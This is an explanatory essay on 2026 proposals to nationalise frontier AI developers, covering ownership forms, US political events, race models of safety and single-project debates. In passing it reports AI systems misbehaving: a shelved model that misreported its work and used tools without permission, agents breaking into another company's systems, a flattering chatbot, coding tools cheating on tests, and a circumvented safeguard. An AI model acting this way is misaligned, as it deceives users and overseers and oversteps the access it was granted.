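# Nationalising frontier AI developers: catastrophic risk, shared gains and accountability

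## What does nationalising an AI developer mean?

A government nationalises a company when it takes ownership of it, and with that the power to direct it. Governments have nationalised railways, coal mines, banks and oil companies. In 2026 some American politicians and writers proposed fully or partly nationalising frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind.

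Some of the proposals rest on catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes very large harm. A terrorist group could use a model to design a biological weapon, for instance, or people could lose control of AI systems. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, add war between great powers and the entrenchment of an authoritarian regime. They rate the likelihood of catastrophe on the present course, including human extinction, as high. Some people inside the companies share the worry. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Anthropic also withheld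 its Mythos model from the general public because of the model's skill at cyberattack, and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations that maintain critical software.

### Votes and money

An ordinary share carries both control rights and cash-flow rights. Control rights are the power to decide what a company does, through votes, board seats or vetoes. Cash-flow rights are the claim on the company's profits and on the value of its shares. In a company with one class of share, whoever holds 5% of the shares has 5% of the votes and 5% of any dividend. Companies often issue other kinds of share that separate these rights. A founder whose special shares carry ten votes each may control a company while owning little of it. A non-voting share gives its holder a claim on profits but no vote. A golden share lets a government veto certain decisions without owning much of the company.

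"Public ownership" of OpenAI could mean that every citizen gets a yearly payment from its profits, or that officials decide whether it trains its next model. American politicians have used the phrase in both senses.

| Form | Who decides | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| Full ownership | The government, which appoints the managers and can order them to delay, change or cancel a model | The treasury, which also bears the losses |
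| Single national project: a merger of a country's frontier AI development into one organisation under government direction | The government, for the whole country's frontier development | The treasury, if the state buys the companies out; private shareholders too, if the companies take part under contract |
| Large voting stake | Public representatives and private shareholders together | The public in proportion to its stake; private shareholders get the rest |
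| Golden share | Managers and private shareholders, subject to a government veto on listed matters | Private shareholders, almost entirely |
| Small non-voting stake | Managers and private shareholders | Mostly private shareholders; a small part goes to the treasury or to citizens |
| Soft nationalisation: state control through contracts, security rules and legal orders, without ownership | The company, except where those contracts, rules and orders reach | Private shareholders |

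Full ownership and a single national project are often discussed together, but neither requires the other. A government could buy OpenAI and leave it to compete with Google. It could also merge the country's leading research teams under its own direction while their former employers kept a financial interest. The project that Barnett and Scher describe also has a geopolitical aim, with the US government racing to build advanced AI and gain sole control over its development worldwide.

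A large public voting stake is the hard case for any definition of nationalisation. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants the public to hold half of the biggest AI companies, with voting shares and equal representation on their boards. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he describes this as a power to block harmful decisions and push for helpful ones. *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, from the Washington news site NOTUS, says the plan would in effect bring the companies under federal control. The same law could nationalise one company and only restrain another, depending on who holds the other half of the votes. If a founder held them all, the public side could only force a stalemate, but if they were split among thousands of investors who never vote as a bloc, it would win nearly every vote.

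Smaller government stakes are already common in the United States. In 2025 the Trump administration took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, a stake worth more than $50 billion eight months later, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2026). In *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize*, Masnick (2026) attacks both that deal and the government's golden share in US Steel. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts roughly 20 private companies in which the administration holds equity, golden shares or warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price), according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

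None of this is nationalisation in the sense above, but a stake without votes can still affect how a government behaves. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in whether it limits the release of an OpenAI model.

### Control without shares

Soft nationalisation can give the state substantial control over a developer without any shares changing hands. Officials can demand test results before a model's release, cap the size of a training run, vet a developer's customers and staff, or reserve computing capacity for defence work. The Cairo Review expects the United States to escalate in stages. The government would first seek visibility through mandatory reports, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. It would then grant permission conditionally, with a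 say over risky deployments and the release of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In the third stage, operational integration, a developer would run classified projects, depend on defence and intelligence contracts and keep some models in secure facilities. A formal takeover would become a serious option only if those measures disappointed the government or a crisis struck.

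The article lists four events that could speed this up:

- a model that crosses a recognised threshold of danger, for example in cyberattack or biology
- a big training run or jump in capability that officials learn about too late
- military dependence on frontier models
- a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough

Part of the escalation has already happened. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary 30-day window in which developers can give the government access to a model before release. Days later the government, which owned no shares in Anthropic at the time, restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of the company's Mythos 5, because it believed that someone had found a way round the model's safeguards. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) describes the restrictions as export controls. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and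 did not justify broad restrictions.

The term "soft nationalisation" can be applied too broadly. The Cairo Review places even President Biden's 2023 order, which required developers to report safety-test results, on the path of soft nationalisation. But a duty to report leaves every decision with the company. By that standard, any firm that files accounts with a securities regulator would also be on the path to nationalisation. The label is more useful from the stage of conditional permission onwards, when an official can stop a release.

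A government might stop short of buying the companies mainly because it may want only certain kinds of control. It can secure AI for its own cyber operations, and keep it from China, without paying for a trillion-dollar company or running a consumer chatbot. With Google DeepMind, it also avoids having to separate the laboratory from the rest of Google. The Cairo Review also raises unsettled questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law, and concludes that private ownership under heavy state direction, much as in the defence industry, suits the American system better.

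This forecast is reasonable for a government that sees AI as one strategic industry among several. It is weaker for a government seriously afraid that the next model might escape human control, which would probably find a way past the obstacles in compensation law.

### Four reasons for public ownership

*The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, lists safety, security, job protection and wealth-sharing together as the usual grounds for central control of a new technology. Supporters of nationalisation also group their reasons together. These reasons should be considered separately because they call for different rights over the companies.

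The control rationale is the argument that the state should own AI developers because competition leads them to give catastrophic risk too little attention. A company that slows down for safety risks losing customers, investors and staff to a rival that does not. Supporters argue that a state owner could accept the delay.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) write that the founders of OpenAI, and later of Anthropic, feared companies like Google and Meta would steer AI towards unsafe outcomes. The founders set up laboratories that were supposed to put humanity first, but according to Schneier and Sanders, the market then made both protect investor value. If that diagnosis is correct, the remedy has to include control rights over how fast to train, what to test and when to release, because a dividend would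 not address the problem.

Sharing the wealth from AI requires only cash-flow rights, and perhaps not even those. In April 2026, OpenAI itself proposed a public wealth fund, a state-run fund that holds shares for citizens and pays them or the treasury from the returns. The fund would give people who own no shares a stake in AI-driven growth. Axios mentions two alternatives that don't involve shares: a levy on AI companies' pre-tax income and a tax on tokens, the small units of text that models process.

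Sanders also argues that the public is owed repayment. AI companies trained their models on books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, so he sees the public as reclaiming what was its own. He compares this body of knowledge to Norway's oil, whose proceeds fill a national fund now worth more than $2 trillion. The claim concerns a past wrong and would stand even if AI were perfectly safe. Money could settle it, and board votes would be an odd way to compensate people for the use of their work.

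A state that wants control of a developer for national security often wants it over different decisions than one trying to reduce catastrophic risk, and sometimes wants the opposite outcome. Armed forces that depend on a model want assured access to it and the power to override the supplier's limits, which was the issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. A state that takes over a developer for this reason may want it to move faster and drop its safety restrictions. People who support nationalisation to reduce catastrophic risk could therefore get state ownership but the opposite of the safety policy they wanted.

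Senator Sanders draws on three of the four. His article opens with the fear that AI could come to act independently, with catastrophic consequences, but is mostly about wealth and where the training data came from. He accordingly asks for both votes and money in his bill.

### How the idea reached US politics

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a government stake before the senator did. According to NOTUS, he suggested it to Donald Trump in early 2025 and raised it again with senior officials in the spring of 2026, as a way to spread the economic benefits of AI.

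The public argument began in June. On 1 June, according to Thomson Reuters, Sanders used a speech on the Senate floor to preview his plan for a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. NOTUS then broke the news that officials had held preliminary talks with major AI companies about a voluntary transfer of shares. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and a political opponent of Sanders, told the site that the government should take as much as half.

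On Friday 5 June Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and spoke of making Americans a "partnership" in the AI revolution. That morning David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had warned that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of corporations and government. Lichtenberg also quotes Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, who had been telling other technology executives for six months that the state would nationalise their companies.

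Sanders would compel AI companies to hand over half their stock to a public fund, whereas Trump had voluntary stakes in mind and was interested in the profit, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*. The two still sounded alike for a few days, and Trump himself said they were not far apart on the economics.

His cabinet had not settled where the shares would go. Mueller reported on 17 June that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund (another name for a public wealth fund). Executives at Microsoft and Meta had already reacted coolly to the idea, as had some Republicans in Congress, including Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, who called it a "head-scratcher".

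Sanders published the text of his bill on 18 June. His office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, emphasises control more than his article did and says that Americans must be able to slow AI down. According to Roll Call (2026), the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

On 2 July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) bases the stake's value on OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the conversations were very preliminary. Axios noted that a deal would probably need an act of Congress, since the government's purchase of a stake in Intel had relied on an existing law for the chip industry. Investors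 told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt.

Calls for outright takeover came later and from outside government. In August, Schneier and Sanders proposed that if stock-market investors decided OpenAI and Anthropic were worthless, the United States should take them over and run their research as national laboratories and their computing centres as public utilities. Because the proposal depends on financial failure, it fits awkwardly with the control rationale, under which the leading company is the dangerous one. Ackerman, writing on 30 October, set no such condition. He called AI a weapon of mass destruction and argued that it could not stay in the hands of oligarchs.

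In an interview with *TIME* on 28 September, published on 1 October, Trump said no to nationalising the frontier laboratories. When asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had with Intel, he replied "I might." Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, adds that both Anthropic and the administration had denied discussing a stake in that company. No agreed government stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or any other frontier developer had been announced by early December 2026.

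## Does competition crowd out attention to catastrophic risk?

The control rationale is strongest when its supporters accept that the founders and staff of AI companies care about safety, but argue that this makes little difference to what the companies do. OpenAI and Anthropic are the usual examples. As Schneier and Sanders point out, both have governance structures that in theory oblige them to put their mission before profit, but hardly anyone believes that they run that way. If founders who set out to resist commercial pressure failed, the next well-meaning founders probably will too.

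Some of the staff agree. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he thought that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger replied to Coxon with his estimate of the chance of extinction, and stayed in his job. Ackerman calls it nihilism to keep building something one believes might kill everybody. A more charitable reading of Hubinger's choice supports nationalisation more strongly. A researcher who expects a rival to build the system anyway may reasonably prefer to stay and work on making it safe, and a whole company can reason the same way, so each has grounds to continue as long as the others do.

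OpenAI accepts part of this diagnosis. In its *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, treats it as uncontroversial that companies will struggle to keep safety standards high under competition in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He wants common standards and outside verification, but does not ask the state to buy out any company.

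The control rationale conflates the race between developers with an externality, meaning a harm that falls on people other than those whose decisions cause it. Either could exist without the other, and ending the race might leave the externality unchanged.

### What the owners stand to lose

Suppose that a company worth $1 trillion is about to release a model. If all goes well, the release will add $200 billion to the company's value, but it has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe that destroys the company and does $20 trillion of harm to other people. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any release with a small chance of enormous harm.

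| | If all goes well (98%) | If catastrophe follows (2%) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | gain $200 billion | lose $1 trillion | gain $176 billion |
| Everyone else | no change | lose $20 trillion | lose $400 billion |
| Society as a whole | gain $200 billion | lose $21 trillion | lose $224 billion |

The owners gain $176 billion on average, so they release the model, although society loses $224 billion on average. With these stakes, the owners would go ahead at any risk below about 17%, even though society as a whole would be better off if they stopped at any risk above about 0.9%.

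Lawsuits would do little to close that gap. Even if the company still had its full $1.2 trillion after the catastrophe, victims could recover only 6% of their losses, and shareholders cannot lose more than they invested.

The table leaves out what users gain. People may get far more value from a model than they pay for, and if that surplus exceeded $224 billion, the release would be worth the risk on average. Owners ignore this surplus just as they ignore the harm, so they take too much risk only when the expected harm outweighs the benefits they cannot charge for. People who worry about catastrophic risk believe this is true of frontier AI, while someone who thinks the risk is one in a million will believe the benefits are larger.

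Some catastrophes would also harm shareholders. An AI system that killed everyone would kill them too, which gives them a non-financial reason for caution. But a shareholder who considers only their own life and their family's still ignores the risk to about eight billion other people.

Even without rivals, the owners would expect to gain $176 billion from the release, and the public would expect to lose. A rival makes delay more costly for the owners. If six more months of testing would halve the risk, from 2% to 1%, the testing would be worth $12 billion to the owners (one percentage point of $1.2 trillion) and $212 billion to society (one percentage point of $21.2 trillion). A monopolist would do the testing if the delay cost it less than $12 billion. A company with a fast rival might lose most of its $200 billion gain by waiting, so it would release at once. The monopolist is more careful,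 but it would still refuse to spend $50 billion on tests that are worth $212 billion to society.

This limits what ending competition could achieve. A single developer run for its returns would face the same figures, whether private investors or the treasury owned its shares. State ownership helps with the externality only if the officials in charge take the $20 trillion into account.

### A model of the race

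*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, models the race on its own. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as it should, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

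A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if the race ends in disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level depends on how far ahead it is. Write *s* for the leader's safety, *d* for its lead in capability over the runner-up, and *e* for enmity. The reasoning goes like this:

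1. To overtake the leader, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It would then win, with a probability of about *s* − *d* that its AI works. Overtaking is therefore worth about *s* − *d* to it.
2. If the runner-up stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the runner-up then gets 1 − *e*. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
3. The runner-up stays behind as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least as large as *s* − *d*. This simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.
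4. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. The runner-up could overtake by dropping its own safety to 0.1, but that would be worth 0.1 to it, the same as staying behind (0.2 × 0.5), so it would gain nothing. With the same lead, the leader could choose total safety if enmity were 0.1, and the chance of disaster would be 90% if enmity were 1.

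The danger is therefore greatest in a close race between teams that would hate to see each other win. AI companies seem to fit that description. Brundage observes that they are often suspicious of one another, and that some define themselves as safer or more open than the others. Distrust of rivals led to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and in the model such distrust counts as enmity. A team that enters the race because it thinks it is more responsible than the others can therefore make the outcome less safe.

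Armstrong and colleagues also average the chance of disaster over all possible leads. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, their formulas give a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five. Halving the enmity lowers the two-team figure to 42%. They suggest that merging teams is the most helpful way to reduce the number of competitors, which supporters of a single national project could cite.

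The model's oddest result is that risk falls when the two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. At full enmity it falls from 67% to 50%, and at half that enmity from 42% to zero. This is because a team that can see a rival just behind it has a reason to cut its precautions. Transparency could therefore increase risk. In its November post, OpenAI announced that it would publish how its models' perplexity scores (a measure of how well a model predicts text) change over time, as a step towards a common yardstick of progress. Rivals could use the scores to see how close they are. However, OpenAI wants the yardstick to help trigger safety checks that every developer has to pass, and the teams in the model cannot make that kind of agreement.

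Armstrong and colleagues' results rest on these assumptions:

- One team wins outright, and only the winner's precautions matter.
- Each unit of safety costs the same amount of speed.
- Chance fixes each team's capability, and no team can raise it by investing more or copying others.
- All teams feel the same enmity, and none would rather have a disaster than see a rival succeed.
- Each team knows how its precautions affect the risk, and the teams settle at a point where none of them gains by changing course alone.
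- No regulator, court, customer or agreement between teams interferes.
- A disaster leaves every team with nothing, including the team that caused it.

The last assumption removes any externality from the theoretical model. The teams give disaster its full weight, and a team without rivals would choose total safety because it would gain nothing by cutting corners. The trillion-dollar monopolist, by contrast, would release its AI model even without rivals. A real developer both faces competition and bears only part of the harm a disaster would cause.

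Several of the other assumptions fit the industry of 2026 badly. So far, the race has no single finishing line. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, then GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna later that month. Gangwar (2026) calls this pace breakneck in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. A company that loses one round can come back in the next, so it has less reason to stake everything on a single release. That could change if AI systems take over most of the work of building their successors, because an early lead might then grow too large for rivals to close. OpenAI reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers the prospect of such self-improvement one reason for "extreme caution".

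The model is useful for seeing which changes would raise or lower the risk, but its 80% figure should not be read as a forecast. Even the model's usefulness for comparing changes depends on whether making AI safer really slows development.

### Do safeguards follow the rivals?

AI companies could be lax about safety for reasons other than competition. The externality would make even a monopolist lax, and so would inexperience or bad management. Stronger evidence that competition is the cause would be a company weakening its safeguards because a rival had weakened its own.

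Some companies have said in writing that they might relax their safeguards if competitors do. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, in April 2025, it said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also still keep its safeguards on the protective side. Brundage found that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's 2025 policies also allowed them to relax their safeguards if others did. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

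These clauses are the best direct evidence for the race, because a company worried only about its own profits and liabilities would have no obvious reason to tie its precautions to a competitor's. They are not conclusive, because a company that cared only about safety might write the same clause. Once a rival sells a tool for designing pathogens, refusing to sell a similar one protects fewer people. The clauses also only permit a company to relax a safeguard, which doesn't show that it has done so.

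Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, company leaders also decide which safeguards to adopt. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the leaders can accept or reject, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. This arrangement would be sensible at most companies, but here the executives who weigh a delay for safety also have to explain it to investors.

To judge how companies actually behave, Brundage looks at how long outsiders get to test a model before release. In 2025 the companies' own documents typically described external testing that lasted from a few days to a few weeks. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held a finished model back for many months. Brundage accepts that some of the change came from companies getting better at testing. But if that explained all of it, he argues, they would be catching more of their models' known faults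 before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and Anthropic's Claude Code and other coding tools turned out to cheat on programming problems.

His argument is good but does not fully establish its conclusion. The number of faults that slip through depends on how hard the models are to test as well as on how hard the companies try, and the models of 2025 could do much more than those of 2023. OpenAI also gives a technical reason for faster testing. It says it can now improve a model without a big new training run, so it has built automated tests to keep up with more frequent versions, but it does not explain why the versions need to be so frequent.

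Developers' security against theft is also weak. Brundage cites a RAND study that found frontier developers were years away from reliable protection against the most capable state hackers, while the same developers expected to build extremely powerful systems within months or years. A company has a selfish reason to guard its models, since a thief could use them to compete with it. If it still spends too little on security, haste is a plausible explanation, although security at that level is hard for anyone.

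In its July 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−, while xAI and Meta each got a D. No company got more than a D for its planning against existential risks. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and its reviewers had to rely largely on what companies chose to disclose. Even so, competition cannot explain why Anthropic did better than Meta, since they compete in the same market. Leadership and company culture must matter as well, and a new owner could improve or worsen either.

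Departures and reorganisations are harder to interpret. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Coxon's resignation shows that someone with inside knowledge thought the danger serious enough to leave, but the colleagues who disagreed with him had no occasion to say so publicly. Ackerman notes a suspicion that talk of apocalypse is meant to advertise how powerful the products are before the companies sell shares to the public. Coxon denied that such warnings were a marketing stunt, and his word is more credible than a press release because he gave up his job over the danger.

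### OpenAI's delays in 2026

The best evidence against the control rationale is that OpenAI slowed down several times in the second half of 2026 while its rivals carried on.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in a coming model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that fell short of its stricter security rules and slowed Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, says the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. The new monitoring systems used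 about a fifth as much computing power as the models they monitored, and the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays" to the company's research.

A company locked into the race as tightly as the model's teams would not have slowed down. But OpenAI was under other pressures besides competition. Its AI agents had just broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and TechSpot points out that the slowdown came little more than a week after Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that refused to slow down. OpenAI had also filed in June to go public. A developer in that position would make the same announcement whether it wanted to put safety first, feared Congress, or worried that another break-in would frighten investors.

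OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra met the critical threshold, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes it as the first model to reach that level. Under the framework, the company delayed the model by weeks and then released it that month with stronger safeguards.

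On 28 September OpenAI went further and confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article, calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes by using outside tools that might be unsafe.

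The decision refutes the crude version of the control rationale, which says that a company facing competition will always release its models. It is weaker evidence against the race model, in which a leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for less than a month, so OpenAI could choose not to release an upgrade without leaving customers with an old product, and it released another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A harder test would be whether a company would withhold its best model for a year while a rival took its customers.

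OpenAI says that its pauses hurt it competitively, and it has asked for common rules ever since. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) notes that Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined other industry leaders in September in calling for slower development. Their joint call suggests that a developer would lose ground by slowing down alone. Large developers can also have more self-serving reasons to ask for rules, such as burdening smaller competitors or heading off stricter regulation. Whatever their motives, antitrust law limits what they can agree among themselves, and an American agreement would not bind Chinese developers.

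### The "race to the top"

Amodei has long argued that competition can make AI safer. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company wins customers and recruits by adopting a good safety practice, and its rivals then have to copy it. Some history supports this. Anthropic published a policy that tied its safeguards to its models' capabilities in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. No law required any of them to do so. But the companies also copied clauses that let them relax their safeguards if a rival does.

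In a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give a more commercial reason for expecting cooperation. They propose an "AI cartel" of states and companies that would enforce common standards, mainly so that outsiders could tell military AI from civilian AI. In their view, companies would join because governments pay a premium for compliant products and might shut other firms out of lucrative markets. If they are right, the state makes safety profitable by being a large and demanding customer.

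Ordinary customers will pay for safety that protects them, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which lied about its work and used tools without permission, whatever the company thought about catastrophe. The safeguards on GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills are better evidence for Amodei's position. They mostly protect people who never bought the model, so market demand does not obviously explain them. A hospital that uses a chatbot to summarise its records gets no benefit from checks that stop another customer designing a pathogen, and a biologist whose legitimate questions keep triggering those checks may move to a rival with fewer of them.

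## Would state ownership end the race?

A US government that owned OpenAI, Anthropic and their domestic rivals could merge them or order them to stop competing, but it would have no such power over developers abroad. Niall Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled AI races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement between the two countries. There are smaller contenders too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Nationalisation could therefore end the race between companies while the US and China kept racing, perhaps faster.

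### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case for a single American project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He accepts the race with China and wants the US to win it with time to spare. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be in charge of developing superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. In his account, the leading developers will merge more or less voluntarily, Congress will pay for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner thinks a joint venture that works for the Pentagon under contract, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, is more likely than outright nationalisation.

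His argument depends heavily on security. He doubts that any private company can keep its models from Chinese intelligence once stealing them becomes Beijing's top priority. He thinks only the government can vet and monitor researchers closely enough and protect the data centres. The United States has a lead only if China can't immediately copy each new model. A merged project could then "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems, which separate companies could do only by agreement.

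Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation would be enough, because he expects the decisive year to resemble a war, with the situation changing every week. He imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because safety measurements are ambiguous, just as intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. He is not confident that a government project would handle this well, but he thinks start-ups would be worse.

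Others share his worry about theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. The report followed a year of work on the problem, and it still warns that securing a national project would not be easy. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AI programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb.

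*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* objects that the bomb is a poor analogy for most military technology, and asks which step of AI development China couldn't reproduce. China could probably reproduce the software that turns a model into a working agent, since a few engineers can build it in months. If the hard step is making advanced chips, export controls can limit China's access to them regardless of who owns OpenAI.

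### One Western project or several?

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare a single AGI project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They use "Western" mostly to mean American, and their single project could result from a merger or from closing every developer except the leader.

They expect less racing within the country, though the drop may be smaller than it seems. Teams inside one project can still compete with each other, and regulation could have slowed separate companies anyway. A merger would also end any "race to the top" on safety and remove rivals who have a reason to look for faults in the project's systems.

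The effect on model theft is harder to predict. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each and better access to government protection. It would also be a more valuable target, so China might attack it earlier and with more effort. A very large project might be easier to enter than several small ones, since every extra building and employee is another way in. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would probably make models harder to steal, but would do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China. They also see no reason in principle why the government could not secure several companies, either by protecting them itself or by imposing strict standards.

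This weakens Aschenbrenner's argument for a merger. If the government can put guards and vetted staff into three companies, security is a reason for government involvement but not for a single project. Some readers of the article objected that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. That is true if all the projects hold equally dangerous models, but if one is well ahead, its own security matters most.

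Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is "very unclear" whether a single project would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would probably be bad overall, mainly because it would concentrate power. They also expect it to intensify the race with China. They acknowledge that they could be wrong if, for example, regulation fails to slow separate companies or China lacks the chips to respond.

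Their verdict also depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI. The two put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, a lower estimate than many others in the field give. As one reader pointed out, concentrated power is a worry only if people still control the AI. Someone who thinks people will probably lose control should care more about whether a merger makes that less likely.

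Another reader argued that merging developers under state ownership would reduce the risk of catastrophe, because each additional project is another chance to build a disastrous system. If five projects each have an independent 5% chance of building one, the overall risk is about 23%, compared with 5% for a single project. But developers that use similar methods will tend to make the same mistakes, so the difference is probably smaller. It could disappear if the merger made the remaining project more reckless.

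Readers also disagreed about how much a merger would slow progress. One expected a large slowdown and cited nuclear fusion, where research stalled after governments concentrated it on a few designs. Another replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets and electronics. The Manhattan Project is of little help in judging a merger's effect on speed, because almost nobody in the West was working on a bomb before it began. Other readers objected that the Trump administration might put someone in charge who did not understand the dangers.

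### Two states in the race model

A faster project can build a longer lead, which would let it stop without falling behind. Hadshar and Davidson point out that pooling the West's computing power might therefore reduce racing later on by giving the United States more time to pause at the critical stage. They also give reasons this might fail. China might merge its own developers or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A large bureaucracy might work slowly. And politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to order a pause.

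Going faster now also leaves less time for safety work along the way. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) observes that if developers replace their AI systems twice as quickly, researchers have only half as long to use each generation for safety work. Speeding up makes sense only if the time gained for safety work near superintelligence is worth more than the time lost earlier.

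In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so a longer lead raises safety and greater enmity lowers it. If the leading American company is 0.1 ahead of its closest rival, another American company, and enmity is 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

Suppose the government now merges the American developers. The closest rival is then Chinese and 0.2 behind, so the lead has doubled. But two hostile governments mind losing to each other more than two companies do. If enmity rises to 1, the safety level is 0.2/1 = 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 75% to 80%, even though there are fewer teams.

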